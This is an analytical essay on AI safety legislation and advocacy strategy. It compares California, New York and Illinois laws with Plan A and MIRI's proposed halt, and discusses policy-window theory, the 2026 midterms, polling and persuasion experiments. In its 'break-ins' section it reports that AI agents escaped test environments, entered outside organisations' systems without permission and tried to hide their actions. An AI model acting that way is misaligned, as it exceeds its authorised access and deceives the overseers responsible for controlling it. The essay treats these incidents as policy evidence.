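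Major developers had reasons to accept SB 53. According to the act's findings, they were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the act required little change from them and also bound any rival that had disclosed less. Companies will be less willing to support a duty that would stop them from releasing a model.

Revenue thresholds removed another group of opponents. SB 1047 had no minimum revenue, so founders of small companies could imagine it applying to them if they ever raised $100 million for a training run. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 put their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. A well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers could therefore escape most of those duties. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. SB 1047 would have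 let a state agency adjust the computing threshold itself.

The last concession was often to delay a requirement rather than delete it. The Illinois audits, the California register and the European rules on high-risk uses all survived this way. Delay is better than deletion because opponents have to win another vote to remove the requirement. But they sometimes do, as the Omnibus shows, and a technology can change a great deal in two years.

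Fear of losing to rivals affected governments differently depending on what they regulated. Lawmakers could require audits and reports without giving foreign companies much of an advantage, since any company selling in the same market has to comply. But a cap on training would have directly raised the fear of losing to rivals, and none of these governments adopted one.

### The distance to Plan A or a halt

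The most powerful enacted provision is probably the European Commission's authority to take a dangerous model off the European market. The most demanding American provision is the Illinois audit requirement. Neither lets officials stop a company from training a more capable model in a Californian data centre and using it there.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. California's frontier law, SB 53, requires developers to publish information only for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's maximum. Europe's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP, and crossing it triggers tests and reports rather than a ban. The enacted laws therefore don't cap the size of training runs, which is the central demand of a halt. They do give officials practice in measuring training runs, which they would also need to do to enforce a halt.

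Plan A requires governments to know who owns the world's AI chips, and SB 1047 contained a small step toward this. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether the customer planned to train one, and keep records for seven years. They would also have needed the ability to cut the customer off. The rule would have covered only clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes tens of thousands of H100s, so it was much looser than Plan A's register of anyone who has bought more than 10,000. Wiener left the rule out of SB 53, and neither New York nor Illinois adopted it.

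The state laws also require far less research transparency than Plan A would. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which include most of the training methods that the plan would make public. Plan A would also begin by stopping all new training, which none of these laws does.

Even SB 1047 would have left most of the gap between what governments were asked for and what they adopted. It set no limit on capabilities and would have allowed any training run whose developer had taken reasonable precautions. Much of the bitterness over its veto was about a choice between two policies that were both far from what Plan A or MIRI recommends. Still, the bill would have let a court forbid a release, which would have been more useful in an emergency than having an agency that can only receive reports.

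### The case for the weaker laws

Supporters of SB 53 can defend it on its own merits, not just as a substitute for SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, but nobody knows precisely what that means for a frontier model, and the bill offered only a list of considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive". A court might have settled the question years later, after a disaster and with hindsight. Meanwhile, developers might have spent their effort on documents that would look good in court. SB 53 makes developers publish what they do, so researchers can compare companies and find out which precautions work, and a later legislature can then require those.

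There is a similar argument for delaying audit requirements. If a state requires audits before competent auditors exist, companies will hire incompetent ones, and the public will trust models that nobody has examined properly. Newsom's worry about false confidence in 2024 was close to this. On this view, California's approach of establishing auditors first and perhaps requiring audits later is more sensible than Illinois's.

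Critics of strict licensing, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, would add that a vague duty backed by enormous penalties suits companies with large legal departments. It might also discourage developers from releasing models that others can download and modify, because a developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's machine. SB 1047, however, limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Mild laws are also easier to copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar except for the audits. That similarity makes it harder for companies to tell Congress that they face 50 incompatible regimes.

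These are good reasons to begin with transparency but weaker reasons to stop there, because gathering evidence helps only if somebody can act on it. Anthropic wanted to develop outside testing gradually in 2024, but changed its position on these grounds. The California committee quotes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei argues that the risks are now "clearly here" and that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. He has a commercial interest in rules that his company can meet more easily than a newcomer could, but OpenAI and Google could meet them too.

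The argument for patience also depends on how much time there is. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a state that begins with reports in 2026, adds audits in 2028 and considers stricter duties in the 2030s is moving at a reasonable pace. On Kokotajlo's median forecast, the first Illinois audits would take place in the last year before AI research is fully automated, and California would open its register of auditors just afterward.

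## How events and public opinion change what can be enacted

No government has capped how capable an AI model may become, and few politicians would vote for a cap now, though that could change quickly. Political scientists have two well-known accounts of how a politically impossible measure becomes possible, and the events of 2026 offer a test of both.

### The Overton window and the policy window

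In the 1990s Joseph Overton, who worked at a free-market think tank in Michigan, suggested ordering the possible policies on an issue from least to most government control. Politicians can support only some of these policies without risking defeat at the next election, and that range is now known as the *Overton window*. Overton thought that politicians mostly follow the window and rarely move it, so people who want a policy outside it must first persuade the public.

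AI policies might be ordered from voluntary promises, through compulsory audits and a power to block dangerous models, to a ban on superintelligence. Which of these are politically acceptable depends on the electorate. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and said in early December that AI development should count as a national emergency, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He probably risks little in Vermont, but a Republican facing a primary in a state where Trump is popular might risk much more.

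A policy can stay inside the Overton window for decades without becoming law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in Washington, John Kingdon tried to explain why some measures pass when they do. He described three largely independent processes. Officials come to see some conditions as problems they should address. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. Politics changes through elections, shifts in the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A measure has its best chance when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide, and somebody takes the opportunity to join them. Kingdon called this a policy window. It soon closes, sometimes because people lose interest and sometimes because they believe a minor measure has dealt with the problem.

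The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Scott Alexander cites him in Astral Codex Ten to explain why anyone would publish a plan as unlikely as Plan A. Alexander argues that whoever has a plausible plan ready when the crisis comes will shape the future. He challenges Plan A's opponents to say what else they expect a frightened government to do.

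Alexander's version is stronger than Friedman's, because the ideas about AI now lying around include a government takeover of the companies and a faster race against China. Friedman's claim is also hard to refute, since whenever a shock changes nothing, its defenders can say the shock wasn't a real crisis.

### The break-ins

Plan A's scenario relies on a series of alarms to convince the American government that it has lost control of events. Several real alarms occurred in the summer of 2026.

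OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. According to a senator's letter summarised in The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026), the agents reached the company's internal systems and code, then tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's own technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), shows that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents had also got into other outside parties' systems.

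Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that by October, agents from major technology companies had broken into the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies.

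These were serious security failures, but far less serious than the catastrophes that Plan A and MIRI's treaty are meant to prevent. Their political importance depended on whether people saw them as signs of something worse. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, one of the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

### The response in Washington

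Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 9 September, seven weeks after the company's disclosure. His stated reason makes this a clear case of an event causing a political response. He wrote to Sam Altman that "new, disturbing evidence" had sparked the inquiry, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His letter described more than 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages, figures that METR had published two weeks earlier, so the published investigation seems to have mattered as well as the break-in. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reported on 11 September that senators of both parties were sending OpenAI separate demands for information.

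The companies' reasons for acting are less clear. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on the same day as Hawley's letter, but it had wanted federal rules to align with state ones since at least 2025, so it might have made the call anyway. Amodei's proposal to slow the pace of development, published on 12 September, is more clearly linked to the break-in, which he named as one of his reasons.

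None of this changed the president's position. By 14 September, Axios reported, Trump had said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On 29 September, the day he signed the voluntary White House Accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while he opposed regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to pass a law before the November elections, although a few senators were still trying. By the end of the month, the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed in time was one about electricity costs, which News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called "relatively toothless".

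The Senate hearing on 30 September, titled "Rogue AI", closed without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Altman declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, as manufacturers of faulty products do. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public disclosure of what the systems can do and what goes wrong with them. Senators split over whether slowing down would give China the lead. In Kingdon's terms, senators had recognised a problem and had several proposals to choose from, but political conditions did not favour enacting any of them.

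The break-in made possible a lawsuit that sought limits on OpenAI's agents without action by Congress. On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company in California over the break-in. The group asked for a court order, not money, to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Liu reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

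Other measures were proposed before July, so the break-in could not have prompted them, though it may have won such proposals more support. Illinois legislators passed their audit requirement in May. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

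The bill to ban superintelligence, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is a closer case. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency could protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation, as OpenAI's agents had done two months before. This suggests that the break-in influenced the drafting. This criterion also makes the bill's target rather different from Plan A's, since an AI system can be very good at breaking into secured systems without outperforming the best human experts at virtually everything.

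### The November elections

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

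Voters' worries were more local than Casar's remark implies. The researchers who wrote in The Conversation had asked 1,000 American adults in August why they opposed data centres. The most common reason was environmental damage (28%), followed by noise and other effects on daily life (15%). Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Democrats had settled on the issue about a year before the election. That was well before any agent broke into Hugging Face.

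Opponents of data centres leaned towards Democrats, by 48% to 25% in House races, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But Democratic candidates were telling their supporters that data centres were bad, so the association may partly reflect the party's influence on its supporters' opinions. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the centre of AI development. He switched sides late, announcing a halt to new permits, but still lost.

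The backlash still changed what politicians could do about AI. Lau and colleagues report that by early December more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is supposed to investigate future incidents quickly and advise Congress on them. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Early in December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, whereas the best-known demand in 2023 was for a six-month pause. In Overton's terms, the range of policies politicians can support has widened, at least for those on the left.

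Plan A would have the United States build data centres in Mongolia. But according to The Conversation, Trump threatened days after the election to penalise American companies that build them abroad.

### What the polls measured

In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, asked American adults about the pace of AI and what they wanted from the government. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the main results. A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults the week before found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, the headline result in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Nazzaro and Frazin, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, report on NBC's November exit poll of actual voters.

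| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, adults | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| AP-NORC, same poll | Government ensuring that AI stays under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Slowing or stopping AI | Most would slow it, very few would stop it |
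| NBC exit poll, November, voters | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | About two-thirds said more harm |
| NBC exit poll, same poll | Data centres in the vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

These results are encouraging for people who want governments to act on AI risks. The concern also crosses party lines. In an AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

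However, people who say AI is developing "too fast" do not necessarily support a ban on superintelligence, or any other law. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers mattered to about as many people as human control did. Wage insurance could satisfy someone who answered "too fast" because a self-driving lorry might take his job, but it would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI. The CBS result counts against a halt more than against Plan A, but "slow" could mean a 14-day wait between models or a decade of international supervision, and people who support the first may well reject the second. One poll taken in September also cannot show how much the break-ins changed people's minds, because that would require answers to the same question from before July.

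### Why broad support may not move votes

A legislator cares less about how many voters agree with a policy than about how many would change their vote over it. Suppose 70 of 100 voters favour compulsory audits and 30 oppose them, but only 3 supporters and 6 opponents would change their vote over the issue. A legislator who backs audits would then lose a net 3 votes, even though most voters favour audits.

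It is uncertain whether AI is still such an issue. Shortly before the election, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) described polls in which voters did not yet rank AI highly. NBC's exit poll then found that data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters. Both findings can be right, because a voter may have several major factors. When voters had to weigh AI against other concerns, the economy, high prices, corruption and the state of democracy came first, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. They describe the NBC question as being about data centres, while Crowell & Moring describe it as being about "AI and data centers". If the question was only about data centres, the 56% figure shows little about how important AI safety is to voters.

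Voters also did not clearly favor either party on AI. Pointer reports that 23% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans and 39% said neither.

Organised opponents also have the advantage that blocking a law is easier than passing one. A federal bill must pass both houses and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million on the elections, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won. Public First, which wants stricter rules and is backed by Anthropic, spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

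The win rates are weak evidence of either group's influence. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) looked only at races where money could have made a difference, and found that most of what the crypto and AI committees spent there went to losing candidates. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising in Florida to support Byron Donalds, but he still came out in favour of state AI regulation. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI money. He has an interest in their believing this, but Donalds's support for regulation is consistent with his claim.

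### Would a serious warning make the ideal feasible?

Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks resistance to regulation will collapse all at once. He told AP that even politicians who want AI developed without restraint recognise that their position isn't tenable, and that once it breaks it will "break dramatically". American history offers some support. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the United States once banned alcohol, which was far more drastic than taking over a few companies. But the country repealed Prohibition after 13 years, about as long as Plan A would have to last.

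For a warning to bring about something like Plan A, three things have to happen. The warning must frighten the government while there is still time to act (probability *w*), the government must respond drastically (*d*), and the drastic response must resemble Plan A (*s*). The chance of getting Plan A by this route is

*w* × *d* × *s*.

With invented values of 50%, 40% and 20%, the chance is 4%. Having a detailed plan ready mainly raises *s*. If Kokotajlo and his co-authors doubled *s* by publishing theirs, the chance would rise to 8%. That increase could easily justify the effort, though a government would still be far more likely to do something else.

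In April 2025, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten has since reprinted, Alexander predicted that people would fear AI hacking before they feared AI-enabled biological weapons, and that this would put intense pressure on governments to step in. But he thought it would hurt the people who wanted a pause, because nobody would want to let China's automated hackers get ahead. He was right about the hacking and largely right about the argument over China. The federal government has come under pressure, but so far it has adopted only a voluntary accord.

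The bills now before Congress mostly address the harm that people saw. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to be able to shut their systems down. These are sensible responses to a break-in, but none would delay the next generation of AI. The measures Trump might sign are narrower still. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggested to AP that Democrats try to match their proposals to the White House's framework from March. AP lists protecting children, containing electricity costs and respecting intellectual property among the framework's aims, but not keeping AI under human control.

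A spy scandal prompted the government to do more about chips in four weeks than it had done about runaway agents in four months. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed that a woman close to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer already accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries, that a week later it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and that leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department may already have been preparing some of these measures.

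Kingdon's account explains the difference well. Officials already saw Chinese access to chips as a problem, bills to restrict it were pending, and the department could use its existing powers. It also helped that nobody had to believe in superintelligence to support the restrictions.

The scandal brought one component of Plan A closer but made the agreement at its centre harder to reach. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, which is practice for the chip register that Plan A needs. But one of the bills would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and access to American technology is much of what Plan A would offer China in return for its cooperation.

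A worse AI incident might overcome obstacles that the Hugging Face break-in did not. Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, is already revising it to preserve stricter state laws and to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. If every Democrat in the new Congress supported a bill like hers, it would still need the votes of four Republican senators to end debate. If Trump then vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if no seats were vacant. Until he leaves office in January 2029, a warning would help such a bill more by persuading him than by persuading 30 members of Congress.

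## Whether advocates should ask for the whole policy or a part that can pass

Suppose an advocate has 45 minutes with a legislator and believes that nothing short of an international halt will be enough. She can ask for the halt, which the legislator will probably refuse to support, or for an audit law, which might pass. People who agree about the danger of superintelligence disagree about which she should ask for.

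### Groups that ask for the whole policy

MIRI (2024) said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It expected the usual political process to reduce most safety bills to ineffective compromises, and thought legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that their own children were in danger.

MIRI gave three reasons for saying all this bluntly. First, many other groups were already building coalitions and trading concessions, and MIRI claimed that many of those groups' staff agreed with it in private but watered down the message in public. Second, it thought audiences had gone numb to political manoeuvring. Third, it doubted that anyone would accept such drastic measures without hearing the full reason for them. MIRI wrote, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it," and accepted that officials might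 stop inviting it for a while.

In September 2025 MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. The book proposes that governments forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A draft treaty that MIRI's researchers published two months later would allow sixteen.

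Yet even MIRI has a smaller request for governments and companies that won't stop now, which is to install an "off-switch". By this it means the controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to stop later.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, briefs legislators in person. Its staff began in the UK in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80–85% of the legislators she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. She asked each of them to support a statement that mentions the risk of extinction. Over 100 legislators had done so by February 2026, although staffers and MPs had warned that nobody would put their name to a statement that used that word.

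ControlAI (2026) has published figures for its campaign. Outsiders can check some of them because the campaign's supporters take a public position and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported on it independently.

| What ControlAI reports | Figure | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers briefed by March 2026, in all countries | 279 | Little, since the meetings were private |
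| UK lawmakers supporting its statement | Over 110 | Supporters' public statements; City AM counted over 100 |
| Share of briefed UK lawmakers who became supporters | About 1 in 2 | The supporters, but not the number briefed |
| Messages to US and UK lawmakers | Over 160,000, from over 30,000 people | Little, since the count comes from its own website tools |
| House of Lords debates | 2 | That they took place, but not how far ControlAI caused them |

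The share of briefed lawmakers who became supporters rose from a third in May 2025 to about half. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that once 40 to 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues. Those colleagues may have been sympathetic already, and legislators who accept a meeting are not a random sample. ControlAI also didn't test a milder message on a comparable group. Its results refute the prediction that nobody would sign, but they can't show that blunt language won more support than cautious language would have.

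The statement was also more moderate than ControlAI's reputation suggests. It called for binding government regulation of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI's staff were blunt about the danger from the start, but they turned to a ban only as legislators came to understand the issue.

ControlAI has since asked for the ban itself. It drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the UK, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 (Mondaq, 2026, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*). More than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two houses, urged the prime minister to back it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills introduced by individual members rather than the government rarely become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon,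 While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes them as a way to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers.

#### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The institute's website has shown 134,015 signatures. The organisers wanted to create common knowledge, so that people who opposed a rush to superintelligence would know how many others did too.

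A one-sentence statement can attract such different people partly because it leaves so much open. Someone who wants a halt lasting decades can sign it alongside someone who expects scientists to solve the problem in five years. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Miotti, ControlAI's founder, cites the same statement as evidence of political momentum behind an international ban.

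Campaigners for the whole policy can overstate their case. The Future of Life Institute published a poll in which only 5% of Americans supported the unregulated status quo, and its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% didn't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because someone can favour regulation and still want the United States to build superintelligence first. A more direct finding from the poll was that 64% said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

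### People who ask for a part

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, said the bill was meant to support innovation while adding "commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk". Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, saying that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one.

Anthropic has since lobbied for a federal bill under which independent evaluators would examine frontier developers. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model that might cause $1 billion of damage or kill or injure more than 50 people, and no other federal agency could stop a release. A spokesperson called these "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* in Tom's Hardware.

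Some supporters of such measures aren't settling for less than they want. Amodei considers a general pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so for him an evaluation law isn't one part of a pause he would rather have. MIRI's complaint about watered-down messages applies only to people who privately think much more is necessary.

Some people have supported modest measures while openly saying that more is necessary. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a united world could reduce the risk much further with a long, enforced, global pause. He still supported companies' responsible scaling policies because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had serious reservations if he had expected them to make it less likely.

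In October 2024 Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst much more sceptical of regulation, wrote an article in *Time* calling for frontier developers to disclose more. They disagreed about the danger, but both wanted the public to see what the companies were building. Kokotajlo did not have to play down his fears to write it, since disclosure is useful whether or not those fears turn out to be justified.

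### Trust, access and looking strange

García Martínez advises advocates never to change the message to please a party, because legislators compare notes and will notice. In the 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so an advocate who sounds ashamed of a view teaches them that it is shameful. These are reasons to be open about the danger, but an advocate can do that and still ask only for audits.

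Sounding strange does hurt advocates. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. When a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, people in the room laughed. The laughter wasn't a permanent obstacle, since senators held a hearing on rogue AI three and a half years later, but officials who laugh at an adviser are unlikely to call her when they need help with a clause.

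ControlAI's staff reduce this disadvantage by citing other people's authority first. García Martínez opens by showing legislators the 2023 statement in which Hinton, Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies said that AI could cause extinction, and lets them read the list of names. Legislators who might dismiss a stranger's opinion then want to know what worries the people building the technology.

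Officials also need steps within their power, and a backbencher cannot negotiate a treaty with China. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then she has raised practical next steps earlier in her meetings. She also tells advocates to decide in advance which parts of a policy they can concede, which she compares to telling a building's load-bearing walls from its windowsills. Her advice is sound, but it doesn't settle the argument between advocates of the whole policy and people who favour small steps, because they disagree about which parts are essential. MIRI would say that an audit law without a limit on capabilities leaves out the essential part.

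#### Teaching officials that a weak measure is enough

The most serious argument against asking for only part of a policy is that officials may think that part is all that is needed. If every expert who visits a senator recommends audits, the senator will reasonably conclude that audits solve the problem.

Experiments on climate policy support this worry. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also support enrolling households in green energy by default, a painless measure with a small effect. This difference disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the green energy measure would achieve, which did not reduce support for that measure.

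An advocate of audits can apply this by telling the senator that audits would leave most of the danger in place. The experiments suggest that she can say so without losing his support for audits. However, the experiments involved a choice between two easily understood climate measures. A senator who hears that a law won't stop the worst outcome may well ask why he should fight the industry over it.

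Researchers have also accused advocates who ask for the whole policy of narrowing the debate. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare texts by MIRI, the technology investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms. They argue that stories of inevitable catastrophe push policymakers towards extreme options and away from pragmatic regulation. Comparing the three texts can reveal their assumptions but not how policymakers respond to them.

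### What the experiments show

A demand for a halt might make an audit law look reasonable by comparison. Psychologists have tested two versions of this idea.

#### Radical groups beside moderate ones

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects its moderate allies in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group but different descriptions of another group in its movement. When the other group used tactics such as violence or destroying property, participants thought the moderate group less radical and supported it more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

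Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The protests may not account for the whole 2.6-point rise, because the survey had no comparison group that missed them and an international climate summit was under way at the same time.

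These results don't apply well to MIRI and ControlAI, which have a radical agenda but use conventional tactics such as publishing books, briefing legislators and drafting bills. Simpson and his colleagues' evidence suggests that this combination would not help moderates. Stop AI, a small group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, is closer to Just Stop Oil. But Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protest lowers support for the movement that engages in it, so any benefit to moderates would come with a loss of support for that movement. The Simpson and Just Stop Oil studies also measured public opinion of moderate groups rather than how legislators vote on bills.

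#### A large request before a small one

In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders, and everyone refused. The researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 50% agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the smaller request. The experiment had 72 participants, but Oliver Genschow and colleagues directly replicated the effect in 2021.

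The average effect is much smaller than in the original study. Thomas Feeley, Ashley Anker and Ariel Aloe combined 35 years of experiments in a 2012 meta-analysis and found a correlation of about 0.13 between hearing the large request first and agreeing to the small one. This is roughly equivalent to 56% of people saying yes instead of 44%. The correlation between hearing the large request first and doing what was agreed was about 0.05, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

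The second experiment in Cialdini's paper matters most for AI policy. When the same person made both requests, over half of the students agreed to the smaller one. When a different person made the smaller request, only about one in ten agreed, fewer than when nobody had made a large request first. Cialdini proposed that people feel they should return a concession, and a newcomer who makes a small request hasn't conceded anything.

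If legislators respond in the same way, MIRI's demand for a halt won't help another group get an audit law. A single group could ask for a halt and then retreat to audits, but if MIRI did so it would give up the plain dealing it relies on. Unlike students in a corridor, legislators also expect lobbyists to ask for too much, and they have months to think and hear from opponents. The UK government rejected both a ban on superintelligence and, as Mondaq reports, the much smaller idea of an emergency "kill switch" for AI models. That is only one case, and the government had other reasons for refusing.

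#### A test with messages about AI

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

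This is good evidence that talk of extinction does not crowd out other concerns, at least among the public. It also suggests that an advocate who wants support for rules on present uses of AI loses little when somebody else warns of extinction. But the participants read headlines and reported their concerns. They did not choose between a ban and an audit law, so the experiment does not show whether asking for a ban helps or hurts an audit law's chances.

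### May an adviser recommend less than she thinks necessary?

Even if understating one's view worked, it might still be wrong. This is clearest for an adviser, because her client relies on her judgement. An engineer who thinks a bridge needs replacing may recommend repairs if the town can't afford a new one. But she must not let the council believe the repaired bridge will be safe, even if she says nothing false about the repairs.

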